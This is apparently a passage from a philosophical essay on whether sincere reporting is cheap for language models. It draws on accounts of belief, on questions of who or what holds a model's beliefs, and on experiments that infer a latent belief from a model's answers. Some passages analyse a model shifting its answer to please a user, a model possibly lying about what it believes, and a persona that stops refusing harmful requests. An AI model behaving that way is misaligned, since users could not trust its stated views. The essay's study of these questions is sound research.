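Ruth passes this test in both interviews. She takes herself to be against admitting communist reporters when the interviewer begins with them, and in favour when he begins with American reporters, and each time she says so. The self-ascription account therefore explains why it seems unfair to call her insincere.

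But it also makes sincerity less useful to the listener. Moran grants that if people were typically mistaken about their own beliefs, sincerity might be worthless as a reason to accept what they say, and he doubts that we would have the practice of telling each other things at all. Ruth may have no belief to be mistaken about, but the effect is similar. Someone who hears her say no learns how the issue strikes her at that moment, but very little about how she would vote next week.

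This test is harder to apply to a language model. A model can output "I believe the bridge was finished before 1900", but that statement may change with the prompt as easily as its other answers. Applying the test would require an independent way to find out what the model takes itself to believe.

### Standing behind what one says

Moran explains why we care about sincere words even if they don't guarantee access to what someone believes. He starts with the example of gratitude. Even when a person's face shows beyond doubt that he is grateful, we still want him to say "thank you". We learn nothing new about his feelings from the words, but by saying them to us, he acknowledges his gratitude and takes responsibility for it.

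Suppose you could read your doctor's mind and discovered that she believes a drug is safe. That would be some evidence that it is safe, but you would have to decide for yourself how much weight to give it. If she instead tells you that the drug is safe, she is answerable for the claim. You can ask her what she means and why she thinks so, and you can assume that she has reflected on the belief and still holds it.

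Moran uses responsibility to explain why sincerity matters, but his test for whether an assertion is sincere is still what the speaker takes herself to believe. A separate account could make responsibility the test, so that an assertion is sincere if the speaker takes responsibility for it. Putriningrum formulates a "responsibility account" of this kind in *The Importance of Sincerity* and contrasts it with the view that sincerity gives the hearer access to a belief.

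The commitment account suits people who have not made up their minds, because taking responsibility for a claim does not require a prior belief. Ruth can take responsibility as she speaks, and her later responses show whether she did. Suppose she says no to admitting communist reporters, and the interviewer then asks whether Russia should admit American reporters. If she says "Of course", then says yes to communist reporters as well, and shrugs when he points out the change, she was never committed to her first answer. If she says "I hadn't thought of that, so I take back what I said", she was. Under this account, people can change their minds, but they have to acknowledge the change and be able to explain it.

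One of the two problems Putriningrum points out is that a liar can take responsibility too. He can assert something he disbelieves and have a justification ready for every question. To rule him out, the account must also require that the speaker not consciously hold back what she believes. If Ruth has no belief to hold back, she meets this requirement automatically, so her sincerity depends entirely on her commitment.

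The other problem is that people who speak spontaneously often haven't committed themselves to anything. Putriningrum imagines a friend, Petra, who panics and says "Look, there's a bear" when she only fears that there might be one. Petra doesn't want to deceive anybody, but she hasn't thought about whether she is making a claim or giving a warning, or whether she could defend what she said. So a listener who knows only that a speaker is being open can't conclude that she will stand by her words. Many survey answers are probably like Petra's, because the interviewer moves on without asking for a defence.

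### Finding out what one believes by thinking about the question

All three accounts allow Ruth to think before she answers. How much thinking she needs depends on how people find out what they believe.

The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that someone who wants to know whether he believes there will be another world war normally thinks about armies, treaties and governments rather than examining his own mind. He would think about the same things if he wanted to know whether there will be another world war. Philosophers use the term *transparency* for this way of answering "Do I believe p?" by considering whether p is true. Moran made it central to his book on self-knowledge, *Authority and Estrangement*.

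Transparency takes no effort when a belief is settled. If someone asks whether you believe that Paris is in France, you think about Paris for an instant and know the answer. Williams has such cases in mind when he says that sincerity is normally just a lack of inhibition. But he also describes cases in which a thought occurs to the speaker, but not as something he would assert. The speaker then considers other relevant reasons to decide whether he believes it, "where that means, in such a case, whether it is true."

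To find out whether she believes the United States should admit communist reporters, Ruth has to ask herself whether it should. She may think of propaganda, then of American reporters in Moscow, and then of whether a free country ought to be afraid of a few journalists. When she reaches a conclusion, she can sincerely say "I think we should let them in", even though the belief may be only ten seconds old. She formed it by the same process she used to find out what it was.

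When a speaker has no settled belief, transparency makes it hard to separate the work of being accurate from the work of being sincere. The argument that sincerity takes little effort assumes that the agent has finished drawing inferences before anyone asks for a report, but Ruth starts drawing them only when she is asked.

Transparency does not guarantee a stable result. If Ruth thinks only about propaganda, she will honestly conclude that she is against admitting the reporters, but tomorrow she may think of something else and reach a different conclusion. Transparency can also miss beliefs that affect what a person does. When the repressed coward considers whether he is a coward, he concludes that he isn't, although his behaviour may suggest otherwise to everyone who knows him.

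Williams suggests that someone who is unsure what she believes may also interpret herself much as she interprets others, with the small advantage that she can feel what she is inclined to say or hold back. Ruth might notice that she leans one way after reading about spies and the other way after talking to her brother. Knowing this about herself would be useful, but it would not give her a view on whether to admit the reporters.

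### Williams on steadying the mind

In chapter 8 of *Truth and Truthfulness*, Williams asks how people come to have steady beliefs. He starts with a character who has hardly any, the nephew of a famous composer in *Rameau's Nephew*, by the eighteenth-century French writer Denis Diderot. The book is a conversation between the nephew and a narrator. The nephew makes his living by flattering and amusing the rich. His moods swing wildly, and he says whatever is in his mind, including that he is a flatterer. "Devil take me if I know at the end what I am," he says.

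Williams considers the nephew unusually sincere, in the basic sense of holding very little back. Even when he flatters people, he is not quite misreporting what he thinks, because for a while he actually becomes the person his audience wants. Then he becomes someone else. The same might be true of a language model that takes on whatever persona its prompt suggests.

If someone's declarations change too often, it is doubtful that they express beliefs. When the changes come "for internal reasons", Williams writes, "they will not be beliefs but rather something like propositional moods." He seems to mean reasons that come from the speaker's passing state of mind rather than from anything about the subject. A weather forecaster who changed her forecast every hour according to how cheerful she felt would not have beliefs about the weather.

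How steady a belief has to be depends on what it is about. Memories and pieces of information must be fairly steady to count as beliefs, because otherwise they would not carry information about anything. Williams allows opinions of people, interpretations of the past and judgments of value to be less steady. For these he quotes another remark by Diderot, that our real opinion is "the one to which we have most regularly returned".

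On this view, a person can waver about euthanasia for years and still have an opinion about it. But the completion date of a bridge is a piece of information, so if a model's answer shifts with the wording of the question, that is stronger evidence that it lacks a belief than the same amount of shifting would be on euthanasia. Diderot's test would also be awkward to apply to a model, or to Ruth, because the most frequent answer depends on which versions of the question people happen to ask.

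Williams thinks that other people do much of the work of steadying us. The process goes roughly like this:

1. Someone asks what we think, and we come out with an answer.
2. The other person relies on it, just as we rely on what others tell us.
3. Because we have said it openly, we feel some pressure to stand by it and to go on presenting ourselves as people who hold that view.
4. Over time it becomes what we believe.

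We grow up among people who need to depend on each other's word, and we learn, without having to calculate it, to have opinions they can depend on. The same pressure affects factual beliefs. If a friend is going to act on what I say, I have a reason to consider whether it's true, and in persuading her I may persuade myself. Pocius (2020), in his dissertation *Truthfulness*, reads Williams as holding that spontaneous expression alone could not produce this stability, and that reflection and engagement with other people are needed.

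I find this a convincing account of how people's opinions become steady, but it leaves open whether they settle on the right ones. If the interviewer happens to ask about communist reporters first, Ruth says no, and she may defend that answer for the rest of her life. Had the questions come in the other order, she might have defended the opposite. Standing by the first thing one says is an easy way to get a stable opinion, but the opinion is then partly an accident. It is better to compare the reasons on both sides before settling, though this takes more work. Williams himself notes that steadiness sometimes brings hypocrisy, frustration and bitterness.

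For a language model, the process he describes can start within one conversation but usually doesn't carry over to the next. During the conversation, the model's earlier answer remains in its context and the user may rely on it, so the model has something to stand by. But when the next user asks, the model has no record of what it told the last one, unless its developers have given it some form of memory. Ruth would be in a similar position if she forgot each interview as soon as it ended and nobody reminded her of what she had said.

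### What a sincere answer costs

When a speaker has already made up her mind, sincerity is easy on all three accounts. She only has to say what she thinks and, on the commitment account, be ready to give her reasons. When she hasn't made up her mind, how much sincerity requires depends on the account.

| Account | What Ruth has to do before she can sincerely say yes or no |
|---|---|
| Matching | Form a belief that is steady enough to count as one |
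| Self-ascription | Think about the question until she takes herself to have a view |
| Commitment | Settle on a view that she is prepared to defend, and to keep unless she finds a reason to change it |

Self-ascription requires the least of Ruth, since the first consideration that comes to mind may be enough. The other two accounts require her to consolidate her conflicting answers into one position that would stay the same however the interviewer began. She could instead say that she hasn't made up her mind, which would be sincere on all three accounts but wouldn't answer the question.

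Consolidation and accuracy both involve weighing reasons, but consolidation often takes less work. The person with ten considerations could settle her opinion by recalling all ten and weighing them together. To be right, she might need an eleventh that she has never heard of, which could take years to find.

Accuracy is sometimes easier to achieve than sincerity. Two people who keep changing their minds about when a bridge was finished can look up the date in a minute, which settles both what is true and what they believe. Ruth can't settle her question this way because she has no record to check.

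A defender of the cheapness argument might reply that sincerity in the moment is enough. Ruth says what she thinks when she says it, and if she thinks something else tomorrow, she can say that then. Similarly, if a model could be said to believe different things in different conversations, it could be sincere in each by reporting what it believes at the time, without needing to consolidate those beliefs.

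This reply has strong points in its favor. A stricter standard would count about half of the people in the 1980 survey as insincere, though most of them were probably just trying to answer a question they had rarely thought about. The reply also fits how we ordinarily use the word "sincere". We say that someone sincerely promised to quit smoking even if we expect her to change her mind within days.

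But the reply saves the argument by asking for much less than people usually want from an honest speaker. Someone who asks a doctor whether a drug is safe wants the doctor's judgment to be the same as if the question had been "Is it dangerous?" If the judgment depends on the wording, the patient can't safely act on it, however openly the doctor speaks. And if Williams is right about propositional moods, an answer that shifts this easily may not express a belief at all, in which case it isn't sincere in the sense of saying what one believes.

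Sincerity in the moment is also not enough once the speaker knows that her answers vary. As Pocius explains, Williams holds that listeners take more from an assertion than its literal content, and that exploiting this to mislead them is no less insincere than lying. A flat "no" usually suggests a settled view. Ruth can say "no" innocently because she doesn't know that she would have said yes in a different interview. If she did know, and let the interviewer write down "no" as her considered opinion, she would be misleading him.

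## What would make one answer the model's belief, and whose belief it would be

The bridge example, like Ruth's interviews, raises the question of whether there is a belief for the answers to match. The model gave "before 1900" a probability of 0.80 when asked directly, 0.60 when the question was reversed, and 0.25 after the user disagreed. To say which of these numbers the model believed, if any, we need an account of what it is to believe something. Philosophers have several, and they lead to different conclusions about what the model believed.

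### Belief as an internal record

On a *representational* account, a system believes something if one of its internal states represents it as true and plays the part of a belief, for example by guiding what the system does. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, apply this account to language models. They doubt that behaviour alone can reveal a model's beliefs, partly because the usual ways of getting honest answers out of people don't work. A researcher can promise a person money for good forecasts, but a model can't collect it and may not care about it. On the other hand, researchers can read every number inside a model while it runs. So Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside for something like a tag that marks a sentence as true or false. They set four tests for it:

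- *Accuracy*: the tags are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: the tags respect logic and probability, and rephrasing a sentence without changing its meaning leaves its tag unchanged.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading the tags works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on the tags to work out what to output, so that flipping a tag changes the output accordingly.

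Passing each test is a matter of degree, and no single test is enough. For example, a tag that meant "most Westerners believe this" could be coherent, and it would also be accurate on well-known facts.

The use test doesn't require the model's statements to match the tag. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a deceptive model would also do better with true beliefs. Researchers can therefore use the representational account to identify a belief separately from the statement that is supposed to match it, which makes the account well suited to defining sincerity.

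If researchers found such a tag and it was 0.70 in all three conversations about the bridge, then 0.70 would be the model's belief, even though the model never gave that number. But if the tag was 0.80 for one wording and 0.60 for the other, it would fail the coherence test, and there would be less reason to call it a belief. A tag that fell to 0.25 after the user's remark would be harder to assess, because the model may have learned something from the remark. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should cohere over a conversation.

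### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a *dispositional* account, on which to believe something is to be inclined to act, think and feel as a believer typically would. Someone who believes the bridge was finished before 1900 will say so if asked, assume it was standing in 1905, and be surprised by a 1910 photograph of it half built.

People can have some of these dispositions without the others. Schwitzgebel argued in *In-Between Believing* (2001) that it is then often wrong to say either that the person has the belief or that they lack it. One of his examples is someone slowly forgetting a college roommate's surname. For years the name may come to mind in some situations and not in others, and there may be no exact day on which the belief disappears.

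In-between believing is different from being unsure. Someone who puts the probability at 0.70 however you ask is unsure, but has a settled degree of confidence. The model has no settled degree of confidence to report, because its confidence varies from 0.80 to 0.25 depending on the conversation. On Schwitzgebel's account, the full description is that the model favours "before 1900" under both wordings and stops favouring it when a user disagrees, and there is no further fact about what it really thinks.

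Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, take a related approach and infer a model's beliefs from its answers alone. They quote Schwitzgebel's suggestion that a model that believes P "consistently outputs P", or something to the same effect, when asked directly. He calls this kind of state "belief*", and it need not involve conscious experience. They also test whether a model draws the obvious conclusions from its answers. If it agrees that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird, it should agree that blackbirds have wings.

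A criterion based only on direct answers would be useless for judging sincerity. A model that gave the same false answer every time would count as believing it, so the criterion could never identify a consistent liar. To allow for lies, the account has to include other dispositions, such as how the model bets or what it assumes when it plans a journey over the bridge.

### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

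*Interpretationism* also starts from behaviour, but it attributes beliefs and desires together. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe the view in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour and that behaviour is complex enough to need such an explanation. Its desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals.

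An interpretationist might explain the bridge answers as follows:

1. The model gives "before 1900" a probability of 0.70.
2. It leans towards saying yes, which adds 0.10 to any probability it states. It therefore states 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80 for "before 1900" and 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 for "1900 or later".
3. It wants to please the user, which takes 0.55 off the last answer and brings it down from 0.80 to 0.25.

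This explanation fits perfectly, but it has three adjustable numbers and only three answers to account for. It would be convincing if the same numbers also predicted the model's answers to new questions. Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran a test of this general kind in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* and found that a single inferred degree of belief predicts the answers of highly capable models well.

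Goldstein and Levinstein think unstable answers may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They see two replies worth developing. The first is that every conversation produces a separate agent. If you ask a model for a poem on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday, the chess player has no interest in poetry, but its beliefs about the board and its desire to win still explain its moves. The second is that the model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and often says things it doesn't believe. Its varying answers would then be evidence of lying.

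They don't choose between these replies, and they conclude that the evidence doesn't yet settle whether models have beliefs and desires. Systems that write and test software over many steps do behave as though they had beliefs about the code and a plan for changing it. But users set their goals, and each session usually starts with nothing carried over from earlier ones.

Other philosophers are more confident that models have beliefs. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that we are right to describe models as answering questions, and that because answering a question presupposes beliefs, we are justified in attributing beliefs to models. Even if this is correct, it doesn't help much in deciding which of the model's three answers is its belief, because the argument supports each equally.

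Millière and Buckner also discuss a fictionalist view, which holds that it is useful to pretend that models have beliefs but wrong to conclude that they do. A fictionalist would have to treat a model's sincerity as part of the same pretence.

### Different beliefs for different purposes

These accounts are easiest to apply when an agent has only one belief on a question. On a *fragmented* account, an agent can hold conflicting beliefs and use different ones in different situations.

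In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis wrote that he had once thought that a street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Lewis thought his beliefs were divided into fragments and that different fragments guided him on different occasions, so he never put all three together.

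Andy Egan has argued that fragmentation can even be an advantage. If some of the ways we form beliefs are unreliable, keeping their results separate from our other beliefs can stop mistakes from spreading. This would be useful however much brainpower we had. A language model that reads text from millions of strangers might benefit in the same way. A false claim about a bridge that it accepts from one user does less harm if it stays in that conversation.

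Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe fragmented minds by listing which information is available for which purpose. For example, someone who can't think of an English word that ends in "mt" may immediately recognise that "dreamt" is one. The information is available to her for checking the word but not for finding it. A similar description of the model would assign it 0.80 for answering the direct question, 0.60 for answering the reversed one, and 0.25 for talking to someone who thinks the bridge is newer.

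But anyone can draw up such a list for any set of answers, including random ones. To count as a belief, a fragment must do more than produce one number. In the conversation where the model says 0.80, it should also tend to describe the bridge as nineteenth-century and bet accordingly. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for something similar, saying that a model might track the truth in a "piecemeal" way. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single internal representation of what is true.

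### Four diagnoses of the varying answers

These accounts suggest four explanations of why a model's answers vary.

The model may have *one belief, reported with noise*. In that case, either it has an internal tag at 0.70 or 0.70 is the number that best predicts its behaviour, and the wording of the question distorts its answers.

The model may have *one belief, overlaid by performance*. Its belief stays at 0.70, but it answers 0.25 because it is playing a part or trying to please someone. Unlike noise, this departure from the belief serves a purpose.

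The model may have several beliefs, each tied to a context, if the fragmented account of belief is right or if every conversation produces a separate agent.

Or the model may have *no belief* on the matter. In that case, no internal state passes the four tests well enough, and no belief we could attribute to the model predicts what it will do next. In-between believing is closest to this case, because the model has no settled view to state plainly, although it does have inclinations it could describe.

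| Diagnosis | What a sincere answer requires | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| One belief, reported with noise | Correcting for the distortion | Small: asking the question in a few more ways may be enough |
| One belief, overlaid by performance | Dropping the act, or making clear that it is one | Almost none for the model, though possibly a lot for developers who have to train it |
| Several beliefs, each tied to a context | Stating the belief in use here, or first bringing the beliefs into agreement | Almost none to state one of them; more to consolidate them |
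| No belief | Saying that there is no settled view, or forming one | Little to say so, if the model can tell; anything up to a full investigation to form one |

The argument that reporting a belief is easier than finding out the truth works well for a single belief, even a noisy one. In the example with a lean towards yes, the model could recover its 0.70 by averaging the 0.80 from the direct question and the 0.60 from the reversed one. That doubles the work of answering, but it is still far easier than finding out when the bridge was finished.

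If a model has several beliefs about a question, being sincere takes little effort only if stating the belief in use is enough. As with Ruth, that is no longer enough once the model knows that its answers vary. But it usually can't know this without trying the question in other ways, which is already part of consolidating its beliefs.

The right diagnosis can differ between questions. A model may have a firm belief about the capital of France, put on an act when a user asks for feedback on a poem, and have no belief about an obscure bridge. The drawbacks in the table therefore apply question by question.

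### Weights, conversations and characters

So far, "the model" has meant whatever produces the answers. But the same weights can generate a huge number of conversations at once, with a different character in each. Before deciding whether an answer matches a belief, we have to decide who or what holds the belief.

The philosopher David Chalmers rejects one obvious candidate for the believer, the model's weights, which store most of what it learned in training. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises his two reasons. First, a model identified with its weights is an abstract mathematical function, which doesn't change during a conversation, whereas a believer can learn things. Second, its behaviour varies so much between conversations that no one set of beliefs and desires would fit it.

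A particular computer is a worse candidate for the holder of the belief. Computers in New York, Texas and California may produce successive replies in one conversation, and each may be handling many other conversations at the same time.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, suggests instead that we talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs", which are tied to the memory of a conversation. The prefix lets him discuss how these states work without first settling whether they are real beliefs. He calls the successive steps of processing in one conversation a *thread*, which can continue even if the company switches models partway through.

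Beckmann and Butlin think that such a switch replaces one mind with another, so they prefer the instance. Their reason is that a language model stores lists of numbers for each piece of text, which it can consult later and which contain more information than the words do. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", they found that it activated a representation of "rabbit" before it wrote the first word of the new line. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would have to process the whole conversation itself and build its own internal states. It would have the words but not the plan, and might write "His hunger grew into a lifelong habit."

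Jonathan Birch rejects both options. He argues that so little besides the transcript connects the steps of a conversation that the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. The stored numbers count against this because they carry information from one step to the next, but that doesn't establish that anyone is there to believe the information.

### The model as an actor

The persona is another candidate. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in a 2023 paper that we should think of chatbots as role-playing. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions is supposed to think of an object at the start. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its answers. But if the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. A human player who switched objects would be cheating, but the chatbot was not hiding anything, because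 it had never chosen an object.

The bridge could be a similar case. The model may hold no particular date before it answers, and may then give whichever date suits the character it is playing.

Beckmann and Butlin note that one could take this picture to mean that there are no individuals to hold beliefs, only a model and a stream of short-lived characters. More recently, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the Persona Selection Model (2026). They suggest that a model learns many personas in pretraining because representing who is speaking helps it predict text, and that later training makes it settle mostly on one of them, the helpful assistant. If this is right, the default assistant is also a character, but a stable one that recurs across millions of conversations.

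Beckmann and Butlin distinguish such deep-seated personas from shallow *roles*. A helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model that researchers have pushed more deeply into the character does not. This distinction separates two of the diagnoses. A shallow role is a performance that leaves the assistant's beliefs in place, while a change of persona may change the beliefs too.

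They also ran a small experiment on how a persona persists. They gave the open model Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had gradually come to speak as a conscious being. Then they edited the numbers it had stored while writing its earlier replies, without changing any of the text. When asked "who are you?", the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the edit and a "language model" all ten times after it. The experiment covers one model and one conversation, so it is only weak evidence that a persona can change what a model says about itself even when the text of the conversation stays the same.

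If personas hold beliefs, there are two ways to count the personas. On the *instance-persona* view, each stretch of a conversation in which one persona is active has its own mind. On the *model-persona* view, the assistant is one mind present in all of its conversations. Beckmann and Butlin consider both views serious candidates, along with the view that the mind is the instance, and leave the choice open. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six ways to think of an AI self, including as a lineage of models and as a model combined with the software around it.

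### One answer, several possible believers

Whether an answer is sincere can depend on whether the belief is attributed to the model across conversations or to the model in one conversation. Suppose that across many new conversations, the model's behaviour fits a belief of 0.70 that the bridge was finished before 1900. In one conversation, a user says they think it was later. From then on, the model describes the bridge as twentieth-century, bets on a later date and, when asked, gives a probability of 0.25 that it was finished before 1900.

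If the belief belongs to the instance, 0.25 is a sincere answer, because it matches how the model reasons and acts in the rest of the conversation. If the belief belongs to the weights, the answer doesn't match it. On the model-persona view, the assistant believes 0.25 here and 0.70 elsewhere, so either number would be sincere. The definition of honesty in *Truthful AI* has the same odd result.

Beckmann and Butlin discuss a contradiction of this kind. Two users credibly tell the same persona incompatible things about a recent event, and it believes each user in their own conversation. Beckmann and Butlin don't find this much stranger than a person believing different things at different times, since different experiences explain the different beliefs. That seems a fair defence where the users supply different evidence. But it doesn't apply to the gap between 0.80 and 0.60, because those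 two conversations differed only in the wording of the question.

When the model changes partway through a conversation, the same thread can continue with a new instance. Suppose one model answers 0.80, and the company then switches the conversation to another model that would have answered 0.30. If the new model repeats 0.80, its answer is consistent with what the user has already heard, and on Chalmers's view the speaker is still the same. But the new instance would be reporting another instance's opinion.

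When a user explicitly assigns a role, a conflict between what the character believes and what the instance believes is usually harmless. If a user asks for the opinion of a Victorian engineer in 1885, and the engineer swears that the bridge will never be finished, the answer can be sincere for the character while the instance believes otherwise. The user knows this is a performance because they asked for one, but someone who sees the answer without the instruction could be misled. The default assistant is a harder case because the user hasn't asked for a performance and sees only the assistant's answers. If anything beneath the assistant believes something different, the user can't tell from the conversation.

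### Does a separate believer in each conversation make sincerity cheap?

A defender of the cheapness argument can now make the reply from the previous section more precise by treating every instance as a separate believer. If one instance believes 0.80 and another believes 0.60, each can sincerely report its own belief, just as two strangers can be sincere without agreeing.

This works well when instances have different evidence. An instance that has just read the town records should report what they imply, and doing so isn't insincere just because other instances haven't read them.

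Treating each instance as a separate believer works much less well for differences in wording. An instance's context includes the question, so each wording creates a new instance. If whatever that instance answers counts as its belief, no model could ever be insincere, and calling one sincere would be meaningless. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who defend interpretationism about language models, warn against dividing the system too finely when looking for believers, and this case shows why.

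The defender could say that the believer is the conversation as it stood just before the question, but this doesn't avoid the problem. The same conversation could have continued with either wording of the question. If the model would have said 0.80 to one and 0.60 to the other, a single believer would still have two conflicting answers. Treating separate conversations as separate believers accounts for disagreement that comes from earlier text, but not for disagreement that comes from the question itself.

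A model may also have no belief about a question until it has reasoned about it. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning the model produced. An instance that has reached a view by reasoning can then report it with little further computation, but the total computation needed for the report includes that reasoning.

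The listener would also lose a good deal. An editor might decide to call the bridge "nineteenth-century" in a guidebook only if the model gives that a probability of at least 0.75. She would then print the description if she asked the direct question but leave it out if she asked the reversed one. Both answers may be sincere for the instances that gave them, but her guidebook still depends on how she happened to word the question.

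She also can't check the answers as she would a witness's, by asking the same question again in different words. If each question creates a new speaker, conflicting answers come from different speakers, and none of them has contradicted itself. Agreement between answers is also weak evidence, because the speakers share the same weights and are likely to make the same mistakes.

The model's track record also becomes harder to use. Perhaps she trusts a stated 0.80 because answers like that have been right about 80% of the time. But the instance she is talking to has never answered a question before. The record belongs to the weights, or to the assistant persona, and is evidence about this instance only to the extent that instances resemble each other. And if the guidebook turns out to be wrong, the instance that misled her can't retract its statement, because it ended with the conversation.

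A better standard would allow beliefs to vary with the evidence in the conversation but not with the wording of the question. An instance that has read the town records could believe something different from one that hasn't, but each would have to give the editor compatible answers to the direct and reversed questions. The model wouldn't have to agree with itself across every conversation, but it would still have to reconcile answers that depend on how someone asks.

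## Evidence on whether one belief lies behind the varying answers

If one belief lies behind a model's varying answers, it should be possible to predict some of the answers from the others. If the model is only playing a role, something inside it should stay the same while its statements change. Researchers have found each pattern in some models and on some questions.

### Inferring a belief from many answers

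Smolin and Wilder worked from the answers alone. They treat a belief as *latent*, which means that nobody observes it directly and each answer expresses it more or less imperfectly. Nine models read 500 cases in each of three domains, and every case left one yes-or-no fact unknown:

- In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile from a US health survey, with details such as age, smoking and salt intake. The unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
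- In the game cases, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The unknown was whether a particular player was one.
- In the scientific cases, it read what two groups of participants saw in a survey experiment. The unknown was whether the first group's average response was higher than the second's.

The model answered 16 prompts about each case. One asked for a probability, and two asked for a rough likelihood, such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. One of these left the standard to the model. The other twelve set a standard in one of three ways, at four levels of strictness. At one of those levels, the three ways were:

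| How the prompt sets the standard | Example |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20% |
| Costs | Missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one |
| Bet | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not |

Anyone who wants the best result on average should say yes to all three when the probability of disease is above 20%, and no to all three when it is below.

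Stating the payoffs makes the decisions much more informative. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that we can often work out what an animal believes from what it does, because we know roughly what it wants. We are usually unsure both what a language model believes and what it wants.

Smolin and Wilder then assume that the model has one degree of belief, z, about each case, and that z affects all 16 answers. For a decision prompt, the probability of a yes is given by

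logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Each prompt has its own α and β, which Smolin and Wilder estimate from the data. They require β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. The model's actual threshold for a prompt is the value of z at which it is equally likely to answer yes or no. When the prompt asks for a probability, they assume that the model's number varies randomly around z.

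If α is 4.16 and β is 3 for the 20% threshold prompt, the model's actual threshold is z = 0.20, as instructed. It would recommend screening 83% of the time for a patient with z = 0.30 and 8% of the time for a patient with z = 0.10.

The formula is deliberately rigid, because a flexible enough formula could encode any set of answers in a single number. It also assumes that z is the only influence the 16 answers share. If some other tendency pushed several answers in the same direction, the predictions would be less accurate.

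### How well one number predicts the answers

Smolin and Wilder tested the formula by estimating its settings from some of the cases and making predictions for others. For each new case, they inferred z from the model's three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

The predictions were good for the most capable models. The concordance index is the share of pairs of cases with differing answers that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5, and the predictions for these models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. They also accounted for about 60–90% of the variation in these models' answers. Weaker models were much less predictable.

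Smolin and Wilder tried adding a second latent number for each case. This should have improved the predictions if the answers depended on both a belief and something else that varied from patient to patient, such as a tendency to say yes, but it made almost no difference.

They also tested the formula in situations it had not been fitted to. They fitted it to two of the three ways of setting a standard and predicted decisions under the third, or fitted it to two domains and predicted decisions in the other. For the best models, the predictions remained accurate even when both the domain and the way of setting the standard were new.

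Another check tested whether the decisions depended on knowledge missing from z, the inferred latent belief. Suppose z is 0.20 for each of a hundred patients, but the ones the model chose to screen turn out to be sick more often than the rest. The model would then have used information that z didn't contain. This effect was small in the capable models.

The most important result for sincerity is that, for the best models, the answer to the single prompt that asked for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Smolin and Wilder measured predictive power as the improvement in concordance over guessing, which scores 0.50. If all the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, for example, the stated probability would recover 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93%, of the predictive power.

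### When a model's bets and its probabilities disagree

The weaker models often had different thresholds for choices that should have been equivalent. In particular, they often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make the same choice in another form.

Suppose the model in the earlier example has a threshold of 0.35 for the bet but still 0.20 for the screening instruction. For the patient with z = 0.30, it would recommend screening 83% of the time but accept the bet only about a third of the time. The answers would seem contradictory, even though the same belief produces both.

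This is the diagnosis of one belief reported with noise, but here the noise follows a pattern, so someone who knew the pattern could correct for it. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief but don't reliably turn them into the right probabilities or decisions. They add that reluctance to bet might also come from risk aversion, in which case the model's preferences would explain the difference. These effects mostly disappeared in the strongest models.

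A model can have high concordance even if its numbers are inconsistent with each other. If it gave every bridge a probability 0.20 higher when asked directly than when asked in reverse, it would still rank the bridges in the same order both times. The formula can also absorb such a constant difference through α. The tests on new ways of setting a standard are more demanding, because a single α and β must fit all of them, and the best models did well on those too.

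### How much depends on the line of reasoning

All 16 prompts told the model to reason before it answered. Because of sampling, the reasoning can differ each time, and so can the conclusion.

Smolin and Wilder measured this with two models at different levels of capability, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, on 30 cases in each domain. Each model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, without being told to settle on a number, and then gave a probability five times after each piece. For a typical case, differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation among the 25 probabilities.

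"Half" refers only to variation within one case, which may be small. If the 25 probabilities for a patient had a standard deviation of 0.10, differences between lines of reasoning would account for a standard deviation of about 0.07. One line of reasoning might then lead to about 0.23 and another to 0.37.

In a further experiment, the models answered all 16 prompts after each piece of reasoning. Answers that followed the same reasoning usually predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning, sometimes by a wide margin. But answers that followed different reasoning still predicted one another better than chance.

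The explanations that posit one belief and several beliefs both seem partly right. Because of the weights, all instances tend towards a similar view of the patient, but each reaches its own version of that view by reasoning. An instance that answers 0.37 may be sincerely reporting its conclusion, even though another instance given the same patient profile would have concluded 0.23.

### What the results mean for the cost of sincerity

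I think these findings are the strongest evidence for the argument that sincere reporting takes a model little work. They suggest that a capable model can have a degree of belief that explains both what it says and what it chooses, and that one simple question is enough to get a good report of that belief, without asking 15 more.

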